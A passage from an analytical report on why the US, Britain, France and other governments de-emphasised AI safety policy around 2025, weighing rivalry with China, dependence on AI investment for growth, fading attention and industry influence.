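American officials had worried about China's AI for years before they turned away from safety. In the 2021 *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the commission's executive director described its mission from Congress as maintaining "the United States' advantage in artificial intelligence". Biden restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and signed the reporting rules a year later. His officials also held talks on AI with China in Geneva, and he and Xi agreed on limits to AI's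 role in nuclear decisions, as Kraus recounts.

Worry about China predated 2025, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden change that year. It may have grown stronger, as Kraus thinks, and the commission's call for a Manhattan Project supports his view. But Biden expanded model testing under much the same pressure, so the new officials' belief that safety rules slow the country down must also have mattered.

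When Trump first promised to revoke Biden's order on AI, his stated reason was censorship, not China. He would probably have revoked it even if China had no AI industry. The argument about China was more useful for persuading people who did not share his complaint about censorship, and he was still using it in May 2026, when he postponed another order on AI.

Rivalry probably had more influence on policies that nobody had yet adopted. A pause would delay American developers by months, and a strict licensing system might too, so an official who sincerely feared China had good reason to reject both, as Vance's answer about a pause suggests. But the same official had little reason to abolish a reporting requirement that delayed no one.

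## The need for growth and the AI investment boom

Worry about growth at home gave officials a reason to oppose AI regulation that was separate from any concern about China. By late 2024, the British government was short of money and hoped AI would make the economy more productive, so it had reason to dislike any rule that could get in the way. In the United States, AI investment came to supply much of the country's growth and much of the value of its stock market during 2025, which made slowing it politically dangerous.

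### Britain's finances

Keir Starmer's Labour government promised growth when it took office in July 2024. The economy flatlined between July and September, according to the BBC's *Starmer asks UK regulators for ideas to boost growth*. Labour had also promised not to raise the main taxes on working people.

Borrowing was not an easy alternative. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent official forecaster, reports in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) that government debt rose from 38% of GDP in 2006 to 93% in 2026, the largest increase in the G7. Annual interest payments rose from £39 billion to £109 billion in six years.

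The forecasts got worse soon after the government launched its AI policy. In October 2024 the OBR had expected taxes to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30 with £10 billion to spare. In March 2025 it cut its forecast for growth in 2025 from 2% to 1%, and the forecast £10 billion surplus for 2029–30 became a £4 billion deficit. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, restored the forecast surplus by cutting welfare and departments' budgets. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (2025), a research group, pointed to an extra £50 billion of borrowing over five years. These figures came too late to influence the AI plan in January or the renaming of the AI Safety Institute in February, but ministers already knew they had little money to spare.

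Faster growth would solve much of the problem without a tax rise. The OBR calculated in 2026 that if productivity growth were 0.5 percentage points higher than forecast, borrowing could end up £50 billion lower, five times the margin Reeves was trying to protect.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of the election, Starmer's government asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had helped organize the Bletchley summit, to write a plan for AI. On 13 January 2025 ministers accepted nearly all of his 50 recommendations in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Starmer wanted to make the country "an AI superpower", and his ministers promised "AI Growth Zones", where data centers would get power and planning approval faster, and at least 20 times as much public computing capacity by 2030.

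The UK government cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, and valued this gain at up to £47 billion a year on average. Horton (2025) reported that three companies had committed £14 billion to AI infrastructure in Britain.

The 1.5 points were a best case. The summary in the OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* adds that the effect depends on how widely people adopt AI, and that the gains might come gradually. Capital Economics, a research firm, estimates that AI added only 0.1–0.2% to British GDP over the past year, or roughly £3–6 billion. But ministers did not need to believe the best case, because by the OBR's calculations a third of the promised gain would cut borrowing by £50 billion.

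In the same document, the government agreed to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, and Starmer listed the country's "world-leading infrastructure for AI safety" among its strengths. Ministers also promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful models, which they said would protect the public from "critical risks" and "provide regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth". In January 2025, then, ministers could still support safety policy despite the need for growth, as long as they could present it as good for business. They repeatedly delayed the bill after that.

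### Pressure on British regulators

On 24 December 2024, Starmer, Reeves and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, wrote to the country's main regulators, reportedly including those for finance, energy, water and competition. In the letter, quoted in City AM's *Starmer demands ‘concrete proposals’ on growth from regulators*, they asked for ideas to "prioritise growth" and said that regulation should not "unduly hold back investment".

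The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, replied on 16 January. In *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), it welcomed the request but told ministers that "your acceptance that we will take greater risks" was crucial. This was unusually explicit deprioritization, because the FCA said it could do more for growth if ministers accepted more financial risk, without claiming that the risks had become smaller.

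The AI plan put similar pressure on regulators. Ministers agreed to ask those with significant AI work to report publicly on what they had done to promote AI innovation. Ministers also promised to look at what regulators needed to reduce AI's risks, but having to report on innovation gives a regulator more reason to approve a doubtful product than to hold it back.

Ministers had poor evidence on the cost of regulation. The UK government wrote in its action plan for regulators that red tape might cost 3–4% of GDP, or about £70 billion. The percentage comes from a report published in 2005, and £70 billion is closer to 2.5% of GDP today. The estimate also covers only costs, so it can't show whether the rules are worth having.

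None of the regulators that reportedly received the letter was responsible for testing frontier models, so the pressure on them explains the government's general attitude to rules better than it explains what happened to the AI Safety Institute, which kept its staff and budget. The pressure does help explain why Kyle was so keen to promise that the institute's tests would not block innovation.

Rachovitsa instead attributes Britain's turn to the government aligning itself with Washington. The timing weakens this explanation for growth policy, since Starmer commissioned the AI plan in July 2024 and wrote to the regulators before Trump took office. The explanation fits better with the refusal to sign the Paris statement and the institute's new name, which both came in February 2025. The two explanations also overlap, because a government that needs American investment has an economic reason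 to stay on good terms with an American president, and two of the three companies behind the £14 billion, Vantage and Kyndryl, are American.

### How much American growth came from AI

The American boom was already large when Trump took office. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts large technology companies' capital spending at $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Forecasts for 2026 kept rising. In February, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $646 billion for the biggest cloud companies. By October, it reported that just four companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, planned to spend a combined total of as much as $740 billion.

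Economists disagree widely about how much this spending added to growth, mainly because of imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imported equipment when calculating it. Carpinelli and colleagues, who work at the Bank of Italy, estimate that a modern rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install, about two-thirds of which is for the rack itself. If a $3 million rack comes from Mexico, American investment rises by $4.5 million but GDP by only $1.5 million.

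The best-known estimate, which does not subtract imports, comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist. He calculated that information-processing equipment and software supplied 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Without them, growth would have been only 0.1%, Fortune (2025) reported. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, later said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

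*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is one of the more careful attempts to subtract imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their figures for two quarters. Knightley (2026) also subtracted imports, for the bank ING, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*

| Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
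|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 92% of growth (Furman) | – |
| January–September 2025 | – | About 20% of growth (Carpinelli and colleagues) |
| October–December 2025 | 0.75 percentage points (Soto and colleagues) | 0.14 percentage points (Soto and colleagues) |
| January–March 2026 | 75% of growth (Sacks) | About 35% of growth (Soto and colleagues) |
| Year to April–June 2026 | 44% of growth (Knightley) | 36% of growth (Knightley) |

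The estimates also differ because no official statistic covers AI alone, so economists have to choose from broader categories, some of which include office computers and photocopiers. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks's 75% includes all research and development. Furman's share was high partly because growth was weak. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8% in the second, so an ordinary contribution from technology could make up most of the total growth.

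The lower figures are the better guide to how much growth a slowdown would remove. If companies stopped building data centers, they would also stop importing servers, and some of the money might go elsewhere. Knightley notes that business investment outside technology fell for six quarters in a row, and he thinks the AI boom was crowding it out. Even the lower figures put AI's share of American growth at about a third by 2026, which is a lot for a single industry.

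Trump's Council of Economic Advisers used one of the higher figures in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), writing that AI investment had raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. The council wrote that this seemed to rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's long-term effect. That doesn't follow, because those forecasts are about how much AI will raise productivity, while the 1.3% reflects how much companies spent on building it. The council also left AGI largely out of its analysis, so it was weighing the benefits of a much less powerful technology than the one safety researchers fear.

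### Dependence on the stock market

AI also supports growth by making shareholders richer. Knightley found that American households' financial assets had grown by $33 trillion since the release of ChatGPT. Assuming people spend 1.5 cents of every extra dollar of wealth, he calculated that this was adding about $144 billion a year to consumer spending, or 0.44% of GDP. This estimate is probably too high, since AI cannot be responsible for the whole rise in share prices, but the effect could still be about as large as that of the data centers.

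A falling stock market would slow growth. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimated that if household wealth merely stopped growing in 2026, economic growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. A fall of about 7% in share prices over the second half of the year would be enough to keep wealth flat. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, says in *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* that AI stocks have "firmly entered bubble territory".

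The Economic Policy Institute also noted concerns that the financing behind AI spending was fragile and could collapse, which would threaten near-term growth. In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues saw no drag on the economy but warned of medium-term risks, because companies have to replace the equipment often and future demand for AI is uncertain. These risks give governments reason to fear anything that might frighten investors, including a new law.

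In the decision model, dependence on AI for growth increases C. In the earlier example, compulsory tests were worth $1 billion more than they cost. If AI adds 0.7 percentage points to the growth of a $30 trillion economy, it contributes $210 billion a year, and tests that reduced that contribution by 0.5% would no longer be worthwhile. When AI was contributing a third as much, the tests would have had to reduce its contribution by 1.5% to stop being worthwhile.

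### Whether dependence caused the turn

The US economy came to depend on AI investment too late for this to have caused the first decisions. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Vance spoke in Paris on 11 February. On 20 February, Oxford Economics' *AI and the US economy* (2025) still judged AI's net effect on GDP to be "negligible at best". Furman's estimate appeared that fall. Vance and the others may have hoped that AI would bring growth, but they could not yet have feared losing growth that came from it.

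The argument had changed by November, when Sacks said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable. Trump made the same case that month, writing that state regulation was "threatening to undermine this Growth Engine", according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). He repeated it in December when he signed his order against state AI laws. In the statement quoted in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also complained about "Woke AI" and warned that China would catch up, so he had added growth to his older arguments without dropping them.

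Even the effort to block state AI laws was not originally motivated by the economy's dependence on AI investment. House Republicans proposed a moratorium on those laws in spring 2025, before anyone was saying that AI was keeping the economy growing. After the moratorium failed, the investment boom gave supporters a new reason to try again.

Tariffs are the best evidence that the White House meant what it said about growth, because Trump was willing to weaken one of his favorite policies to protect the AI boom. He put tariffs on a huge range of imports in 2025, but his administration largely spared the equipment that data centers need, as Axios reported. AI-related products made up 23% of all American imports that year, up from 15% in 2023.

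Economic dependence on AI better explains why the turn lasted than why it began. The boom was harder to give up because the rest of the economy was weak. According to Bove, the United States added only 156,000 jobs in 2025, and manufacturing lost nearly 110,000. AI companies also had more money to defend their interests. Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, argues that lobbying grows with investment and weakens regulation, while the harms that might lead the public to demand rules appear slowly. By May 2026, Sacks, who had left his post in March, said that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

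### The price of a safety rule

Few safety policies would stop progress in AI, and most would cost very little compared with the boom. If Biden's reporting rules cost developers $10 million a year, as estimated earlier, the four biggest spenders planned to invest that much every seven minutes in 2026. The hypothetical $4 billion compulsory testing program would equal about two days of their investment. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's yearly budget of £66 million equals about half a day of the £47 billion a year that ministers hoped to gain from AI.

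Investment grew while rules were in force. Large technology companies spent $245 billion in 2024, when Biden's reporting rules were in place all year, and they planned to spend far more in 2026 even though Trump had failed to get rid of state AI laws. They might have spent more without the rules, but there is no sign of a large effect.

Opponents can reply that the direct cost is the wrong measure because investors care about what a rule might lead to. For example, a test that could delay a release threatens the revenue meant to pay for the data centers. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a fully used AI data center earns back its cost in about a year, so a company would lose about a twelfth of its investment for each month the center stood idle. But a company waiting for test results can still use its data centers to run existing models or train new ones. Only a pause or a very strict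 licensing system would be likely to leave them idle.

Dependence on AI should also make an AI disaster more frightening. If a third of growth and much of the stock market depend on AI, an accident that destroyed confidence in the technology would do far more economic damage than in 2023. In the decision model, L rises along with C. Sacks and Trump talked only about the damage regulation might do to the boom, perhaps because a law can upset investors immediately, while a disaster may never happen.

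## Fading attention to a catastrophe that had not happened

By the Paris summit in February 2025, more than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, no AI system had caused anything like the catastrophe that the Bletchley signatories feared. A minister could lose interest in the danger and give it lower priority without thinking it any smaller. He could also conclude that the danger had been small all along.

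### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that the public becomes alarmed about a problem and then tires of it in a regular pattern, often with little relation to how bad the problem is. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

In the "pre-problem" stage, some experts are worried about a problem that few other people have noticed. Then a dramatic event brings "alarmed discovery", along with great confidence that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realize how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the problem's causes, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored, while a newer problem competes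 for their attention. In the final stage, the problem gets only occasional bursts of interest, but the agencies that the government created during the alarm usually survive.

The history of AI safety follows this outline fairly well. A few researchers worried about advanced AI long before 2022, and governments discovered the subject in 2023 and founded testing institutes within months. In 2024, the fight over SB 1047 drew attention to what binding rules might cost. Attention shifted to growth and China in 2025, but the institutes survived. However, the outline is loose enough to fit many histories, and Downs based it on his impressions of environmental politics rather than on data.

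*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. In most policy areas, this activity had a clear peak decade, during or just after the peak of public concern. In the five areas where both sides of the peak could be compared, activity was on average 66% higher after it than before. The government also replaced organizations more often than it abolished them. Renaming the American and British AI safety institutes is therefore quite ordinary behavior for governments whose interest has passed its peak.

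### Focusing events

An issue often needs a push to get officials' attention. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "focusing event" to the political scientist John Kingdon, who used it in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that makes officials notice a problem. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition to sudden, fairly rare events that harm an identifiable place or group, or reveal possible future harm to one, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time.

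ChatGPT's release in November 2022 met part of this definition because it was sudden, people heard about it at about the same time, and it made them think about future harms. But it was a popular product, not a disaster, so there were no victims to keep the danger in the news once the novelty wore off.

Even a real disaster may not produce new laws. In *After Disaster*, Birkland found that the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and the politics of nuclear power were already polarized. Leicht points out that political support for nuclear power dropped dramatically after the accident, but politicians can turn against a technology without passing a law about it. A moderate AI accident in 2025 might have had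 similar results, because damage to software is hard to film and Republicans and Democrats already disagreed about AI safety.

Leicht worries more that AI may never provide a useful warning. Most dangers do more and more harm until governments have to act, but AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". Whittlestone thought a startling new capability might revive officials' interest without any accident, which is roughly what happened with Mythos in 2026.

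### The alarm of 2023

Kraus recounts that within four months of ChatGPT's release, 58% of American adults had heard of it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the developers did not agree, the signatories, who included Bengio and Musk, wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

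In his Senate testimony on 16 May 2023, Altman said that AI's ability to manipulate and mislead people was one of his greatest concerns, given the election the following year. Two weeks later, he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, also signed it. The Bletchley summit followed five months later.

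Some people who worried about AI had not expected governments to respond so quickly. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls a 2017 argument by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that there would be "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, meaning no event that would make everyone realize it was time to act and socially acceptable to do so. The essay treats the reaction to ChatGPT as a reason to reconsider the assumption that humanity would not pay attention. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about 2023, when governments acted without a disaster, but he looks closer to right about 2025, because attention that lasts only two years is little help against a danger that takes longer to arrive.

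### The 2024 elections

The popular warnings about elections were the easiest to test. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI had made convincing fakes so cheap. The same month, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. In February, AI companies signed the elections accord in Munich and promised to improve their tools for detecting AI-generated content and to assess their models for risks.

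AI was used to deceive voters in the 2024 elections much less than many people had feared. In December 2024 Meta said that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. The accord expired at the end of December 2024.

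This evidence is limited because Meta had an interest in reporting good news and nobody can count the fakes that fact-checkers missed. The companies' precautions may also have prevented some deception. But if AI had decided a major election in 2024, there would probably be clearer signs of it.

### Measures of attention

If fading attention caused the turn, attention should have fallen before or during 2025. Most available measures instead show people paying much more attention to AI than in 2022, and often more than in 2023.

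| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company annual reports that mention AI risk | 4.8% | 9.8% | 30.4% | 41.2% |
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |

The company figures come from *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026). Companies write annual reports for investors and regulators, so a company may mention AI risk because its lawyers recommend it or its competitors do. The figures also combine every kind of AI risk.

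The legislative count, from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, includes speeches in praise of AI. The witness count, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, is the only measure in the table that fell, and in 2025 it was still more than five times as high as in 2022. Members of Congress were therefore still hearing a lot about AI, but a larger share of the witnesses came from companies. Industry supplied 27% of witnesses in the 2023–24 Congress and 37% in 2025, while the share who were academics fell from 25% to 15%.

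News coverage also grew. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted *Wall Street Journal* articles that contained both a term for AI and a word such as "danger", "fear" or "crisis". Their share of all articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with an especially sharp increase after 2022. In many of these articles, the danger had nothing to do with AI. When Shen sorted the articles into recurring topics, none of the topics matched a standard category for failures of AI systems themselves. The newspaper sometimes covered fears of extinction, but too rarely for them to form a separate topic.

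Other studies found that catastrophe was a small part of the coverage. According to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential threats made up 9% of AI risk coverage in Europe and the Middle East, the highest share of any region. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a small Swedish study, found that articles about short-term risks increased much more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term ones. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found language about danger in 44.8% of articles after the release, up from 37.7%, but more of the articles referred to "AI risks" without specifying any.

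Search data are also an imperfect measure of worry about AI, because people search out of curiosity too. Kraus reports that American searches for "AI race" rose significantly after ChatGPT's release, but that phrase suggests more interest in winning than in safety.

None of these measures tracks attention to catastrophic risk from 2022 to 2025. Attention to that risk may have fallen while attention to AI rose, and the choice of summit topics and congressional witnesses suggests that this happened among officials. Downs expected a new problem to push out the old one, but here the new subjects were other aspects of the same technology, such as chips, data centers and competition with China.

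Voters probably did not cause the change by losing interest, because AI safety had never been one of their priorities. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, calls AI policy "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election and notes that it is missing from Gallup's list of the issues that matter most to Americans. Leicht observes that people support safety rules when pollsters ask about them but leave AI safety out when they list their priorities. The peak in attention in 2023 was mostly among politicians, journalists and experts.

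Fading attention also explains neglect better than it explains hostility. A government that has lost interest in a subject lets bills stall and budgets shrink, and Britain's long-delayed AI law may be an example. Lost interest is less likely to explain why the Trump administration revoked Biden's order on its first day, or why it sent the vice president to Paris to say that he had not come to talk about safety. Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel the order, a month after the Bletchley summit, when official concern was close to its highest.

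### What two quiet years should change

The lack of a disaster was real evidence about the risk, but it was weak. Suppose a minister at the end of 2022 gives equal odds to two theories. In one, AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. In the other, it has no chance. Two quiet years are certain under the safe theory and have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, under the dangerous one. By Bayes' rule, his confidence in the dangerous theory should become

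0.5 × 0.81 ÷ (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 45%

His confidence in the dangerous theory therefore falls only from 50% to about 45%, and his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in the following year falls from 5% to about 4.5%. It would take 21 years without a catastrophe to bring his confidence in the theory down to 10%.

The result depends on how soon the dangerous theory predicts trouble.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe in the dangerous theory | Confidence in it after two quiet years |
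|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 49.5% |
| Zero until developers build much better models | 50% |

Most of the serious warnings belong near the bottom of this table. The signatories of the pause letter wanted to stop the training of systems more powerful than any then available. Biden's reporting rules covered models trained with more computing power than any developer was known to have used. Bengio's group treated loss of control as a question about future systems. People who held these views and skeptics both expected 2023 and 2024 to pass without a catastrophe, so the absence of one was little evidence against these views.

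The officials in the earlier example, who put the chance of a major AI disaster in the next decade at 2%, should barely have reacted to two years without one. If they had reached 2% by thinking a 4% risk per decade and no risk equally likely, those two years would lower their estimate to about 1.99%. They would have dropped compulsory tests only if it fell below 1.6%.

### The skeptics' case

Failed predictions gave skeptics a better argument than the lack of a catastrophe did. Officials cannot check a forecast about superintelligence, so they have to judge forecasters by their predictions about nearer events. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The signatories of the pause letter had wanted to prevent the training of models better than GPT-4. By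 the end of 2024 developers had trained several, and nothing terrible had followed. The elections had passed without the expected flood of fakes. In 2025 Sacks made the same kind of argument about the predicted rapid take-off, which had not come.

The argument has some merit. Suppose one forecaster gave an 80% chance that AI deception would seriously disrupt a major election in 2024, and another gave 10%. When no such disruption occurred, an official who had trusted them equally should have given the alarmed forecaster only about an 18% chance of being the better guide. The failure of a confident, dated prediction justifies a much larger loss of trust than two years without a catastrophe can.

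How far that distrust should extend to warnings about catastrophe depends on who gave them and why. It is fairly well justified for Altman, who raised both dangers within two weeks, but less so for the biologists and security specialists who tested whether models could help someone make a weapon, because they relied on experiments rather than guesses about voters. The pause letter and the decision to withhold GPT-2 also give less reason for distrust than the failed election forecasts, because they were precautions against harms their supporters thought possible, not predictions that those harms would happen.

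Although no catastrophe happened in these years, models did better on tests of biology and chemistry. An official could reasonably have trusted the forecasters of 2023 less and still had good reason to think, based on the newer tests, that the risk of an engineered pathogen had grown.

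## Comparing countries and American states

Party politics, the need for growth and competition with China all pushed Washington away from AI safety in 2025, so the American record alone is not enough to separate their effects. Other countries provide a useful comparison because their governments had no Democratic executive order to revoke. If American party politics drove the change, governments elsewhere should mostly have kept their approach to AI safety, especially left-wing ones. If the need for growth or the fear of falling behind drove it, they should have turned away from AI safety too, whichever party was in power.

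### Eight governments

The last column of the table asks whether each change was under way before Trump's election in November 2024.

| Government | In power in 2025 | What changed | When | Under way before the election? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Republicans | Revoked reporting rules for frontier developers | January 2025 | No, though the push for growth was |
| Britain | Labour (center-left) | Refused to sign the Paris statement; delayed an AI bill | From February 2025 | No, though the growth plan was |
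| France | Macron's centrists | Opposed binding rules for general-purpose models | November 2023 | Yes |
| EU | A Commission led by the center-right | Withdrew the liability directive; moved to postpone part of the AI Act | February 2025 to 2026 | Partly |
| Canada | Liberals (center-left) | Let an AI bill lapse; put adoption first | January to June 2025 | No |
| Japan | Liberal Democrats (center-right) | Passed a law to promote AI, with no penalties | May 2025 | Yes |
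| South Korea | Conservatives, then the center-left from June | Passed a law that supports the industry and adds some safety duties | December 2024 | Yes |
| Australia | Labor (center-left) | Dropped a plan for compulsory guardrails | December 2025 | No |

Center-left governments in Britain, Canada and Australia moved in the same direction as American Republicans. Canada's bill died when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament for reasons unrelated to AI, but the next government did not revive it. Its new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. South Korea is the hardest to classify. Its law makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce risks, which is more than Biden's order required, but Kraus quotes commentators who called the law "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's AI Act.

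None of the other seven went as far as the United States. Japan, Canada and Australia all signed the Paris statement that the United States refused to sign, Computer Weekly reported. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, a week before it gave up on compulsory guardrails. The EU's rules for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025. The EU did move to postpone part of the AI Act, but that part covers high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, and has little to do with catastrophic risks.

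Most of these countries are rich American allies, so African countries make a useful comparison. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, rated the AI strategies of thirteen of them. All thirteen put a high emphasis on development. Only two, Nigeria and Morocco, put a high emphasis on safety, and six put a low emphasis on it. Where governments did discuss risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy and bias, and hardly ever the dangers of frontier models. These governments have no frontier developers to protect and no reason to see safety as a Democratic cause. The ratings don't compare earlier years with later ones, so they can't show that these governments turned away from safety. But they do suggest that a government eager for growth will put AI's opportunities first even without Donald Trump's influence.

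### France before Trump

France's position changed a year before the American election. In the spring of 2022 it had proposed extending the draft AI Act to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Cédric O, then the digital minister, said that year that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules from America's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels. Eighteen months after its proposal, France was trying to keep binding rules for those models out of the Act.

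In the meantime, France had acquired a company that built them. O left the government in May 2022 and in April 2023 co-founded Mistral AI, as a shareholder and its adviser on public affairs. The company raised €105 million in June, when it was about four weeks old. That week Macron shared a stage with its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and promised to "invest like crazy" in AI, as Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, reported. (Despite the headline, they quote nothing from him about that danger.)

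The same month, the European Parliament voted to put obligations on developers of general-purpose models. O helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies called the Act a threat to competitiveness, and he warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Macron invited people from Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had seen Macron's office act on something he had said just a week earlier.

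On 10 November 2023, nine days after France endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the European Parliament's negotiators walked out of talks on the AI Act. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports that France and Germany had led a push to withdraw the proposed rules for foundation models, arguing that the rules would hurt companies like Mistral. A week later, Macron said that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves" (Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023)).

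France, Germany and Italy then proposed an alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of what each model could do and where it fell short, and a new body might check these descriptions. There would be no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself" (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023).

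This approach, like Andreessen Horowitz's similar proposal, suits harms such as biased hiring better than engineered pathogens. In 2026, O defended it to a parliamentary inquiry by comparing AI to a hammer, saying that nobody regulates hammers but you aren't allowed to hit people with one. Cyrielle Chatelain, who was questioning him, replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike.

The three governments had very little in common politically. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, is a centrist, Germany had a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals, and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, leads a party of the hard right. One of the sharpest replies came from Axel Voss, a center-right German member of the European Parliament, who said, "We cannot close our eyes to the risks" (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). So Europe's argument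 over frontier models did not follow party lines, even in the month of the Bletchley summit.

France got part of what it wanted. In the deal of December 2023, negotiators removed most of the obligations that Parliament had proposed for ordinary general-purpose models and left mainly transparency rules. But they still required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, to assess and reduce serious risks. Mensch called the final law "perfectly manageable", but Macron said of the planned rules days after the deal, "I think it's not a good idea" (Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023)).

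### How much Mistral explains

The case that Mistral changed French policy rests on access and timing. France's ethics authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning technology shares. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* puts the length of the ban at three years. O nevertheless acquired a stake in Mistral that reportedly earned him €23 million, and he and Mensch sat on the government's committee on generative AI. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied any impropriety. In Germany, ministers and state secretaries met the start-up Aleph Alpha twelve times between June and November 2023, then adopted the company's position that governments should regulate applications and not models.

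O denies that he changed sides. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of his testimony under oath, he said that his views had not moved "one iota" and that he objected only to rules for models, which he said entered the Act in September 2023. That date is wrong, since Parliament had voted for such rules in June and France had suggested extending the Act to these models the year before. He also said that developers above the computing threshold need an authorization, but they only have to notify the European Commission. Still, someone can consistently want strict rules for uses and none for models. O told the inquiry that he regretted the delay to the rules for high-risk uses, including products for children, although those rules would be bad for his new company, which makes such products. That makes his account more believable, though the French government's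 reversal is hard to deny.

That reversal has a simpler explanation than improper influence. In early 2022 the rules would have burdened almost nobody but American companies, so C, the downside for France in the decision model, was close to zero. A year later, France had a promising developer of its own. Macron had supported start-ups since 2017 and wanted this one to succeed. O's access may have sharpened the French position, but Macron would probably have leaned that way without it. Italy, however, signed the same paper even though it had no comparable company to protect.

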